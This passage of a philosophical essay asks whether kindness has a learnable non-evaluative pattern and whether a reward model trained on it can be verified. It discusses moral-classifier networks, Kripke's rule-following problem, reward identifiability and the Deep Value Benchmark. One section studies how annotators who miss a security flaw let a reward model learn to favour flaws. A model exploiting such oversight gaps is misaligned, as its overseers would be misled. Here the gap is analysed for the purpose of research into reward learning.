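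The best repair is to count only the similarities that human learners find natural. For example, people raised on green grass expect it to stay green, not to turn blue tomorrow. The Canberrans' conclusion then becomes that kind acts share a pattern that is fairly easy for humans to learn. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether a network would also learn that pattern easily.

### Networks that classify moral cases

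The Canberrans aimed the learning argument partly at Dancy's particularism. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy replied that people can learn moral concepts from instances that don't share the sort of similarity only a believer in principles could accept. According to Guarini, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. A network in training follows rules for adjusting its weights, but none of them is a moral rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible version of particularism allows for some moral principles and denies only that good moral thinking depends on them. Both sides can therefore welcome a network that judges new cases well, since Dancy can say that it consults no principles and the Canberrans can say that it has found a pattern.

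Paul Churchland had long argued that brains work like this. In *Rules* (2015), he describes moral knowledge as a configuration of the strengths of the connections between neurons. He gives the example of a simple network that recognises emotions in faces. Each of its 4,096 input cells is connected to 80 cells in a middle layer, making 327,680 connections. Learning adjusts their strengths until the network discards most of the information in the picture and preserves what distinguishes happiness from, say, anger. He thinks moral perception works in a similar way, with the brain matching each new situation to a prototype built up from experience. In his example, a child at lunch notices Johnny trying to take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael and sees at once that it is theft.

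Churchland's evidence that rules are unnecessary includes an aunt who lost all language after a stroke and still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. But she had decades of moral education in words before the stroke, so her case shows at most that she no longer needed them. His account also explains how a well-trained judge can go wrong. Suppose a child sees Johnny take a banana from Michael. Johnny may be taking back his own banana, which Michael stole earlier. The child's prototype supplies the most probable reading of what she saw, and it misleads her when a fact she didn't see makes the case unusual.

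Guarini built a network to test ideas like these. It classifies cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and one or more of eight consequences. The network receives each case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which is trained towards 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Another 24 context units hold a copy of the hidden units' last values, which gives the network a working memory. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Training went much better when the network received a verdict after each part of a case than when it received one only at the end. People's verdicts can also change as a story unfolds, as with the Canberrans' verdicts on the broken promise.

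The network arranged cases by similarity, although nobody had specified which cases were similar. Guarini treated each case's pattern of activity in the 24 hidden units as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the points varied most. Killing and revenge moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and relieving extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end. When Guarini replaced "kills" with a meaningless phrase but kept the consequence that Jill escapes a burden somebody imposed on her, the network classified the case as permissible. It classified Jack killing Jill, with no motive or consequence given, as impermissible, although that case had never appeared in training.

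Guarini concludes that the network embodies contributory standards. A total standard has no exceptions, so if killing is wrong in this sense, Jack did wrong by killing Jill whatever else is true. Under a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act, but the amount may vary and other features may outweigh it. This fits his results better than the extreme form of holism on which killing-to-escape-a-burden counts as an indivisible whole. The fit is imperfect, because although the network classified all 37 cases of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, the one such case whose position he measured among the hidden patterns was closer to the permissible cases. He attributes this to the two features having different weights at different stages of the network.

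That result also depends on how one measures closeness. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how spread out a cluster is. If a point lies 4 units in a straight line from the centre of each of two clusters, and in its direction one cluster has a standard deviation of 4 and the other of 1, its Mahalanobis distance is 1 from the first and 4 from the second. Guarini says that he knows of no evidence about which measure people use for moral cases and that a better one may turn up. So Tsu's question about the measure of similarity remains even when there is an actual network to examine.

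The experiment is weak evidence that moral concepts have a non-evaluative shape. Guarini chose the inputs, and phrases such as "self-defence", "revenge" and "an imposed burden" already pick out what a competent judge would look for, which is help that McDowell's outsider doesn't have. A harder test would start from ordinary text.

### Moral labels without human labelling

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran a test of this sort in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They supplied no human verdicts and looked for moral judgements in base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. One item reads "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and its label must be true or false.

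Internal Coherence Maximization starts by giving random labels to a few items. It then proposes a label for another item, or a new label for an old one, and scores the whole set. The score is higher when the model can predict each label from the item and all the other labels, and lower when labels contradict each other, as when A is better than B and B is better than A. The program keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it so that the search doesn't get stuck. The method works only if the labels express some concept that the model has already learned.

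All four models' labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. On everyday moral questions from ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 scenarios, the accuracy of one model with eight billion parameters rose from 65% with simple prompting to 86%, and that of another with seven billion rose from 67% to 96%. The task in the study most like ranking two replies was choosing the more pleasant of two experiences. On that task, the same two models reached only 60%, and a far larger one reached 82%.

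Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model this way. They labelled 4,000 items with the method and trained a first reward model on them. They then used that model to label the rest of the training set, which had about 199,000 examples, and trained a final model on the resulting labels. The final model matched human judgements on 71% to 75% of held-out items, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels.

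This supports the Canberrans more than Guarini's network does. Nobody chose the features, and the search did not use the human verdicts in the two collections, yet the most coherent labelling mostly agreed with them. Something in human writing makes these verdicts predictable from each other. But the researchers could tell that they had found moral judgements, and not some other coherent way to divide the items, only because people had already labelled them. Without those labels, a high coherence score would show that the model had found some concept, but not which one. The items are also mostly clear cases. ETHICS required annotators to agree, in some parts four out of five of them, and excluded ambiguous cases. It had also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of it.

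### Would a perfect reward model refute shapelessness?

If a reward model were perfect, "K-higher" would apply to exactly the same pairs of replies as "kinder than", and its definition would be a formula with no evaluative terms. A defender of shapelessness can object that a formula isn't a real similarity, but this objection is stronger for some formulas than for others.

The existence of a formula doesn't show that there is a pattern to learn, because a complete table of the correct verdicts on replies of a given length would be a computable function, and so would the coin-toss list. Such tables are larger versions of the list "G1 or G2 or G3 or G4". It is better evidence of a pattern if a network much smaller than the table learns from a sample of the verdicts and is then right about the rest. On the coin-toss list, any network would do no better than chance outside its sample.

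Reward models do better than this. Suppose one picks the reply that people preferred on 750 of 1,000 new pairs. If preferences had nothing to do with the text, the expected number would be 500, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 16,$$

so 750 is about sixteen standard deviations too high to be luck. People's verdicts on ordinary replies are therefore not a mess. This doesn't establish that kindness has a shape, because Rosch's account also predicts success on ordinary cases. The two accounts come apart over unusual replies, such as the blunt one that is kind because the user has a deadline in the morning. To show that a pattern runs through all the cases, a model would have to succeed there too.

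Suppose a learner does find a pattern. Whether this refutes shapelessness depends on what counts as a real similarity. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that the class of all possible tin openers makes no sense in physics, because physics has no notion of purpose. An engineer might still train a network to recognise every one of them from photographs. The network's formula would pick out the right objects without explaining why a hooked blade and an electric gadget belong together, which is that both open tins. A defender of shapelessness can likewise say that a learned formula might pick out kind acts without explaining why they belong together, which is that they are kind.

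One version of shapelessness could still be true even if a perfect reward model existed. It holds that nothing unites kind replies in a way that makes sense without the idea of kindness. But McDowell also suggested that there might be no way at all to group just the kind acts in non-evaluative terms, and a perfect reward model would be such a way. If this second version were true, trying to train one would be pointless. McNaughton and Rawling believe in irreducibly normative facts whether or not a descriptive pattern exists, so for them even a perfect formula would not show that kindness is nothing more than the formula.

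### Why the pattern's existence doesn't identify the right model

The Canberrans' argument, if it works, shows that some pattern exists, but a checker needs to know whether a particular network has learned it. She can't use the network's own formula as the specification, because every network matches its own formula perfectly. Each of the ten public reward models that ranked the greatest things in the world so differently is an exact specification. Where two of them give opposite rankings, at least one is wrong, and the checker can't tell which from their weights.

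Reading the formula won't help her either. Guarini calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. He estimates that an operating system with 200 million lines of code would fill about a thousand volumes, and says a computer can make good use of it even though nobody can reason with it. Printed the same way, a reward model with three billion weights would fill fifteen thousand volumes. Tsu overlooks patterns this long when he says that uncodifiability entails shapelessness.

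The checker can run the formula on particular replies, but to judge the results she needs to know which replies are kind, so she still has to rely on people who understand kindness. The Canberrans start from the fact that people apply "kind" correctly to new cases, and infer that a pattern exists. The checker can't assume the same of the reward model, because she is trying to find out whether it gets new cases right.

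## The view that evaluative concepts are no harder to check than others

On the no-difference view, we can check whether a network recognises kindness in the same way that we check whether it recognises horses. We have no definition of "horse" to test the network against, so we run it on new photographs and compare its answers with those of people who understand the concept. Hardly anyone thinks that relying on these people makes horse recognition impossible to verify. Väyrynen gives the main argument for the no-difference view.

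### Outrunning outside ethics

Supporters of shapelessness argue from examples. Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen quotes, observes that people can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt or forgetting to invite a friend to a party, while a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap isn't being cruel. She thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Väyrynen is willing to grant this, but he denies that it has anything to do with evaluation.

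On his account, a word outruns other descriptions when people cannot say, without using it, what unites the things it applies to. Many non-evaluative words seem to be like this. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red". Other examples are "painful" and biologists' terms for the structures of organisms. A structure may develop normally after the loss of a gene, because other genes can do the same job, but the loss of a few cells may disrupt it badly. Biologists may therefore be unable to replace these terms with descriptions of genes and molecules, but the terms are still useful.

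The biological example also counts against Dancy's suggestion that outrunning is typical of concepts that reflect some human interest, such as "cruel", "funny", "tasty" and perhaps "knife". Terms for the structures of organisms don't reflect such an interest. Väyrynen concludes that outrunning shows at most that cruelty can't be reduced to something describable without the word "cruel", which is also true of many things unrelated to ethics.

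He argues that defenders of shapelessness face a dilemma. If many non-evaluative concepts are shapeless too, it is unclear why shapelessness should have consequences in ethics that it lacks elsewhere. If they claim that only evaluative concepts are shapeless, outrunning doesn't support that claim, because a general fact about words already explains outrunning.

Defenders who choose the second option need a separate argument for the strong reading, on which no non-evaluative grouping exists. Väyrynen rules out some obvious arguments. The complexity of kindness isn't enough, since a complex pattern is still a pattern. The claim that values are a special kind of fact isn't enough either, since G. E. Moore accepted it and still allowed that all and only good things might share some natural feature.

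Väyrynen illustrates the first option with the mind. A dog's pain and an octopus's pain may have nothing physical in common. Functionalists can accept this, since they define pain by its causes and effects, which different physical materials could support. Donald Davidson, who held that every mental event is a physical event but that no strict laws connect the mental and the physical, could accept it too. So if pain is shapeless, that doesn't settle much in the philosophy of mind, and it hasn't stopped doctors from assessing pain.

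The dilemma also applies to reward models. If shapelessness prevents anyone from verifying a model of kindness, it should also prevent anyone from verifying a model of pain. If kindness is shapeless in a special way that makes it harder to check, someone needs to explain what is special about it.

### What if arithmetic has no outside test either?

McDowell might accept all of this. He thinks that even a person who continues an arithmetical series relies on inclinations she acquired in learning the rule, and that nobody can state the rule independently of those inclinations. Väyrynen uses "quietism" for the view that thinking in some area is subject only to that area's own standards, which need no outside justification and perhaps can't have one. A quietist about nearly everything could hold that shapelessness has large consequences in ethics and similar ones everywhere else.

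Väyrynen replies first that this objection doesn't really engage with his argument. Philosophers usually use quietism to defend a moderate realism, but shapelessness concerns which things a word applies to, and anti-realists also think that words apply to things. He is also not rejecting shapelessness to avoid its consequences, because he doubts that it has them. Biologists and philosophers of mind, he points out, have debated reduction without asking whether their concepts have a shape. His second reply is that, even if the first fails, nobody can draw the large conclusions about ethics without accepting quietism about much else, and apart from McDowell, most defenders of shapelessness show no sympathy for that.

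The fallback is enough for someone checking a reward model. If arithmetic has no test outside human practice, engineers have been verifying sorting programs without one, so the lack of an outside test can't be what makes kindness harder to verify than sorting. A more likely reason is that people nearly always continue "2, 4, 6" the same way but sometimes disagree about which of two replies is kinder.

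In *Thickness and Evaluation*, a review of Väyrynen's book on thick concepts, Eklund (2014) points out that arguments about words do not rule out properties that people can pick out for themselves only if they share a certain evaluative outlook. Others could still use the word for such a property, just as someone who overhears a conversation about Bob can then talk about him. If kindness is such a property, it differs from being a horse in who can judge whether something has it. Developers would need annotators with the right outlook, which is harder to test for than eyesight.

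### Old trees, selfish acts and good philosophers

Väyrynen adds that some apparent shapelessness may come from ignoring context. The standard for "old" changes with the subject, so an old redwood and an old bumblebee differ greatly in age. An outsider who collected things that people call old would find no age that they share. But in a conversation about redwoods, all the old ones are above some age.

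He thinks many evaluative words work this way, and his clearest example is "selfish". Suppose an act is selfish if the agent takes a benefit for herself when others would have gained more by at least a certain amount. Someone keeps a cake that is worth 5 units of happiness to her and would have been worth 15 to a hungry neighbour. That difference of 10 is enough to make the act selfish in some contexts but not in others. But once the context fixes the threshold, all selfish acts share a feature that a person can understand without thinking about selfishness.

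Being a good philosopher involves several qualities. Väyrynen thinks that if a context makes clarity and originality important, and more so than rigour and carefulness, an outsider would have a decent chance of predicting who else counts as good. This example is less convincing because clarity and originality are themselves evaluative, so the outsider still needs someone who can recognise clear writing. Väyrynen allows that some evaluative words may remain shapeless even within a context. For those, he relies on his main argument, that non-evaluative words can be shapeless in the same way.

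Reward models rank replies, so the relevant concept is "kinder than". Context can still affect a comparison, although it doesn't affect "older than". Väyrynen explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* that how painful something is can depend on both its intensity and its duration, and that contexts differ in how they combine the two. Suppose one pain has an intensity of 8 and lasts one minute, while another has an intensity of 3 and lasts ten minutes. The first is worse if only peak intensity matters, but the second is worse, by 30 to 8, if intensity is multiplied by duration.

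"Kinder than" probably combines several qualities too, such as gentleness and practical help, so two annotators who imagine different circumstances could rank the same two replies in opposite orders without either making a mistake. Developers can reduce this disagreement by describing the circumstances and saying how much each quality should count. If they don't, the reward model learns some mixture of the annotators' assumptions.

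### How engineers check a horse classifier

CIFAR-10, a standard image collection for training and testing classifiers, has ten categories, including horse. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, explain that the "true" label in such a collection is whatever most people choose or whatever its creators decide. They had 2,571 people classify the 10,000 test images, collecting about 51 judgements per image. They chose this collection partly because its images are only 32 pixels square. People make so few errors with sharp pictures of clearly different things that there is little disagreement to measure.

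Engineers accept that a network can recognise horses if it agrees with human labels on pictures it wasn't trained on, so the lack of a definition doesn't by itself prevent verification. Occasional mistakes by the human judges don't prevent it either. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* gives the example of a CIFAR-10 picture labelled "cat". People who checked the picture saw that it showed a frog, and they could correct the label without defining "frog".

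Agreement on held-back pictures can also be misleading. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) reports a classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag common in the horse photographs (*Model Science*, 2025). *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a system that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of speech recordings. Ordinary tests miss such faults because, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the test data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data.

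None of these failures involved an evaluative concept, so they support the no-difference view. They also show that the view offers little reassurance, since even a test for horses can go wrong. *Model Science* describes a stricter kind of test, which uses data from a different time or place. Performance can fall sharply on such data. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on ordinary labels, and the networks correctly classified 83.5% of new pictures from CIFAR-10 but only 49.4% of pictures from another collection, which the researchers had chosen to be unlike the originals. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers labeled the pictures. They counted zebras as horses and gazelles as deer, so a network that didn't classify a zebra as a horse was marked wrong.

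### Is kindness more like "horse" or more like "painful"?

Unlike labels for kind replies, labels for horses can be checked against something other than people's judgment. If someone doubts whether an animal is a horse or a mule, its parentage or DNA can settle the question. Nobody does this for the animals in a photo collection, but such checks could show how reliably people identify horses by sight.

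It also makes "horse" a weaker example than Väyrynen needs. The failure to define "horse" shows only that no other description is part of the word's meaning, which is the weak reading of shapelessness. Ancestry and DNA may still unite all horses. "Red" is a better example for him. Red surfaces reflect light in many different ways and have little in common except their effect on human eyes. Engineers still build instruments that measure colour, using data on how ordinary observers match coloured lights. So a machine can reliably apply a concept that depends on human responses, provided most people respond alike.

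Some evaluative concepts have partial tests. *Making Intelligence* (2022) classes health and intelligence as thick concepts because both describe and appraise people. Doctors can measure blood pressure and count how many patients survive five years. A developer could test whether an explanation is clear by asking readers questions about it, or whether advice was useful by checking whether it solved the user's problem. But *Making Intelligence* argues that values already affect how people define such measures and decide which are valid. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and blood pressure covers only a small part of that.

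It is hard to think of even a partial test for whether a poem is trite. With moral questions, people also disagree about whose judgement should settle them. Nobody has the authority to settle arguments about kindness that a geneticist has to settle one about a mule. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) considers using either ordinary people's morality or the views of experts in ethics as the standard. Ordinary people may be mistaken or self-serving, while the experts are sometimes deeply divided, and some critics doubt that they are experts at all.

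"Painful" is a closer parallel. There may be nothing that all pains share apart from being painful, and different kinds of evidence for pain can conflict. Human patients can report their pain but animals can't, and research on horses shows how much harder this makes checking. *Towards Machine Recognition of Facial Expressions of Pain in Horses* suggests training networks on videos of horses "with known true pain status". A researcher might know a horse's pain status without looking at its face if, for example, the horse had just had surgery. But according to *Analysis of Various Facial Expressions of Horses as a Welfare Indicator*, no single physiological measure of pain is practical in horses, and behaviour is a more specific sign than heart rate or hormone levels.

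Researchers therefore often go back to human judgement. Lencioni, de Sousa and colleagues (2021), in *Pain assessment in horses using automatic facial expression recognition*, based their classifier on the Horse Grimace Scale, which requires a trained observer. *Automated recognition of emotional states of horses from facial expressions* reports that the classifier was 88.3% accurate at separating pain from no pain, and 75.8% accurate with three levels of pain. It also criticises the test because pictures of the same horse could appear in both the training and test data, so a network could get some answers right by recognising the horse. Another pain scale it discusses had never been validated, and its users disagreed significantly.

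Kindness has some indirect evidence of this sort. The grieving user might report a week later that a reply had helped her, or she might miss her deadline because the reply didn't mention it. But people also like flattery, and a child who is refused chocolate for the sake of her teeth probably won't call the refusal kind. People also have much more authority about whether they are in pain than about whether someone was kind to them. So kindness is probably somewhat harder to check than pain, and much harder to check than horses.

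The no-difference view removes a general reason to think verification is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone has verified a reward model for kindness. Doing so requires two kinds of evidence. First, competent judges must give much the same verdicts when asked again, and mostly agree with each other once they know the circumstances. Developers can measure this by giving annotators the same pairs of replies twice and by comparing annotators who have the same information. Second, the reward model's scores must match those judgements on new replies, including replies from sources it wasn't trained on and pairs in which the gentler reply is not the kinder one.

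## Whether finite examples fix which value was learned

Every test of a reward model uses a finite number of replies, and countless functions agree on those replies but differ on others. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the addition example from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. Her earlier sums all fit both functions. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

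### Meaning plus and computing plus

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke's sceptic grants that the woman remembers everything she has done and has access to every relevant fact about her own mind. The sceptic argues that none of these facts makes it true that she meant plus, so more evidence wouldn't help her.

Even the weaker claim that the examples don't determine which function a network computes is a problem for reward models. The weights determine that function, since they fix a score for every input the network can take. A checker can therefore run the network on the equivalent of 68 + 57 and see what it does. But she can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and many other functions would have fitted the training pairs equally well.

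Kripke's stronger claim would matter for the annotators. If no fact settles whether they mean kindness or some deviant "quindness" that matches it on every reply anyone has judged, the reward model has no definite target. But the same argument applies to "plus" and "horse", and engineers still manage to test calculators. (McDowell thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that understanding a word always requires interpreting it.)

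*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the counting argument behind the weaker claim. With *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, there are *k*ⁿ possible functions, and after *m* examples, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ of them still fit. A preference pair has two possible outputs, so if there are a million possible pairs and 100,000 are labelled, 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions fit every label. On any unlabelled pair, exactly half of these functions favour reply A. A learner that treated them all as equally likely would therefore do no better than chance on new pairs.

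Reward models do much better than that, so training must favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias. The checker needs to know whether the bias favours kindness or something that usually accompanies kindness.

For some learners, finite examples do fix what was learned. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) defines a coordinate as a quantity, such as a position or a count, that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer. A coincidence is whether two things, such as two symbols, agree, and it has the same few possible values at every length. A learner that uses a coordinate always has a twin that behaves identically on everything up to the size of the training inputs and differently on some longer input. But if a learner uses only coincidences and a finite memory, and is right on all inputs up to a certain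 size, it is right on every input its memory can hold. This works for column addition because each step depends on two digits and a carry, and short sums already include all 200 combinations.

This is a good answer to quus, but it doesn't help much with reward models. Language models generally use the position of each token, which is a coordinate. A second reward model could therefore agree with the first on every reply of up to 500 tokens and differ on longer ones. The guarantee also requires correct answers on *all* the shorter inputs, and nobody has judged even every possible two-token reply.

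### Dispositions, agreement and natural similarity

One answer to Kripke is that a person means addition by "+" because she is disposed to give sums. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she always forgets to carry, she will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and this account implies that she means a different function, for which 28 is correct. Finally, meaning addition seems to bear on what she ought to say, which can't be settled just by describing what she will say.

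The first objection hardly affects a reward model, which accepts inputs only up to a fixed length. The second is serious for its annotators. If "kind" means whatever they are disposed to pick, then the effusive condolences that bereaved people find hollow are kind by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jared Warren has tried to solve the problem by counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the person isn't drunk, exhausted or hungover. The objection is that a clear-headed person might still mean something else and make the same mistake every time. Rested annotators are still worth using, but rest won't correct errors that people make when thinking clearly.

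Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. People say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre. This practice is useful, for example, to someone buying five apples from him. Developers do something similar when they measure agreement on held-back pairs. But people know from long experience that others nearly always go on adding in the same way. Developers have much less experience with reward models, and the ten they tested on one-word answers ranked them very differently.

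*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) adds that a machine can match the results of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you and ask for reasons. A checker can accept this, because she only needs the results to be right. A pocket calculator doesn't follow rules in that sense either, but she can still check that it gives 125 for 68 + 57.

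David Lewis accepted the naive answer that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding isn't. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that people mean the most natural one that fits their usage. Critics reply that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions, and that people know what they mean by "plus" without working it out from facts about naturalness. The second criticism isn't a problem for a checker, who does have to work out from the outside what a network has learned.

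Her difficulty is that the network's ranking may differ from Lewis's. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which is about an idealised method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses, points out that every predictor favours simplicity by *some* measure. So knowing that neural networks prefer simple functions isn't much use unless one also knows the measure. For a network, "contains more words of sympathy" could be simpler than "kinder", even if a child would find kindness the more natural idea.

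### From rules to tests of language models

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply Wittgenstein's argument to machines that receive written rules. They argue that any such rule allows unlimited interpretations, including some that its author would hate. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces. They compare this with the "flying wedge" in American football, in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. The rules allowed it, but it was dangerous and boring, so the rule-makers banned it. Their reasons concerned skill and flair, which the rules never mentioned.

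Badea and Artus want machines to interpret rules in the light of values that lack codifiable criteria, and they favour teaching by example over explicit instruction. But examples also allow many interpretations, so teaching by example doesn't remove the ambiguity.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that high accuracy on held-back cases, or on a selection of unusual ones, doesn't establish that a model has acquired the rule for further cases, because the test only adds a few more examples to a finite list. They propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to write the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, then use its own formula on a similar problem about ceramic blanks.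 On 214 such pairs, two models solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when using their own formulas.

In another test, the models received a procedure for adding digit by digit and had to write out each step. One model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it got every step right in only 24 of those 90. So a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used a particular procedure. Still, these models may not have been computing something like quus, since a model can add correctly by another method, and people also make more slips in longer sums.

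Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because they could specify the right answers independently, which no one can do for kindness. They also point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model is tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. That difference is easier to reduce, since developers can keep collecting new judgements while a reward model is in use.

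### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

More preference pairs reduce some of the uncertainty, but some would remain even with infinitely many. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that the constant one can add to Bradley–Terry scores without changing any probability may even differ from prompt to prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

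Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the reply. Annotators compare replies to the same prompt, so *c*(*x*), which depends only on the prompt, cancels out of every comparison. If a reply to the grieving user scores 3 and a reply to a tax question scores 5, the data don't show that the second reply answers its prompt better than the first answers its own. This is harmless when the reward model only chooses among replies to one prompt, but it matters if a developer applies the same cut-off to all prompts, for example by discarding every reply that scores below 2.

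Even the gaps between scores can be recovered for a fixed set of items only if the comparisons form a strongly connected graph, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In such a graph, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten one in the other. If every player in one chess club always beats every player in another, the results don't show how much better the first club is. In reward modelling, nearly every reply is unique and takes part in only a few comparisons, so the network's features have to connect them. The network therefore partly determines whether the blunt reply about the deadline resembles a rude reply or a helpful one.

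Disagreement between annotators adds another ambiguity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify how preferences vary among annotators, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. Suppose half the annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each reply beats each other reply half the time. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. If developers pool the choices without recording who made them, they can't tell whether B is everyone's second choice, as in the first case, or the favourite of half and the last choice of the rest, as in the second.

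In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data of different kinds would reveal about a reward. They show that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. An infallible judge who prefers A to B and B to C reveals only the order. If a fallible judge picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, and the errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then the difference in reward between B and C is twice that between A and B. Real annotators are unlikely to follow this formula exactly.

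Skalse and colleagues also show that an ambiguity can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. If an action leads to outcome S or outcome T with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of −8 and 10. Expert demonstrations can't distinguish these two rewards, and it doesn't matter which one a system learns as long as the odds stay the same. But if the action starts leading to S nine times out of ten, the averages become 1 and −6.2. Noisy comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour would remove this ambiguity, but nobody has those. In situations very unlike those in a system's data, the learned reward depends mostly on inductive bias.

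### What the annotator noticed

These results assume that annotators know what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's rating is a weighted sum of the features she believes are present. In one example, a child named Alice cares about four features of stories: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. The amount of each feature in each story is known, so her ratings give four equations with four unknowns, and the only solution is weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1. Only the third story is scary, so without it her ratings would give no information about the weight she puts on scariness.

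In another example, a person rates computer code without noticing that one piece has a security flaw. None of the ratings depends on security, so a reward that *favours* security flaws fits them perfectly. The developer can solve the problem by adding a piece of code with a flaw that the person does notice, provided the developer knows what the person noticed in each case.

For kindness, the developer would need a list of features whose weighted sum gives the right answer. A single weight for unrequested advice won't work, because the right weight depends on other features, as in the case of the deadline in the morning. The developer could add a feature for each combination, but twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. Lang and Forré observe that a list with the single feature "goodness" always works. But that list is useless, because anyone who could measure goodness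 would already have the answer.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had made a related point about concepts. Their Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can only reach the bakery through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked. An observer who ignores her mistake will conclude that she prefers fast food. When 100 people watched similar journeys through a maze, they took into account what the traveller had understood, and their conclusions were closer to those of an algorithm that did the same than to those of one that didn't. Likewise, an annotator who doesn't know that deaths have to be registered may reject the reply that mentions the deadline, and a reward model could learn from this that practical advice is unkind.

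### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which explanation language models choose when a value and a surface feature explain a person's choices equally well. It uses eleven values, including justice, avoiding harm and tradition. GPT-4o proposed the surface features, such as formal or informal address. The researchers kept the 20 pairs of opposites that best combined neutrality and breadth, out of those that crowdworkers rated as shallow.

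In each trial, a model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one set, the user always preferred an AI tool that avoided harm and adapted to its users over one that corrected past errors and never adapted. The test question swapped the surface features, asking whether this user would choose a tool that avoids harm but never adapts or one that corrects errors and adapts. Nine models released between 2024 and April 2025 answered 12,000 test questions, ten for each of 400 combinations of values, features and settings at each number of examples.

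On average, the models followed the value 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All nine were below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The number of examples made almost no difference, as one would expect, because forty choices of this kind give no more evidence than five about which explanation is right. Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

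The options expressed the values clearly, since people who knew which value the user preferred predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. Models also did well on the validation tasks, which told them the values, so they seem to struggle to infer a value from someone's choices. But the validation tasks didn't require people to infer the value from confounded examples either, so we can't assume that people would have scored much above 30%.

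The benchmark measures inductive bias, so 30% isn't a failure rate in the usual sense. The examples supported both answers equally, and the researchers decided which one to count as right. They accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. Anyone who had watched a stranger choose the adaptive tool forty times might expect the stranger to choose it again. Still, the bias towards surface features was strong. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because the instructions established which answer was right.

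The experiment tested learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. It didn't test trained reward models, which learn from far more pairs, in which the confound is usually imperfect.

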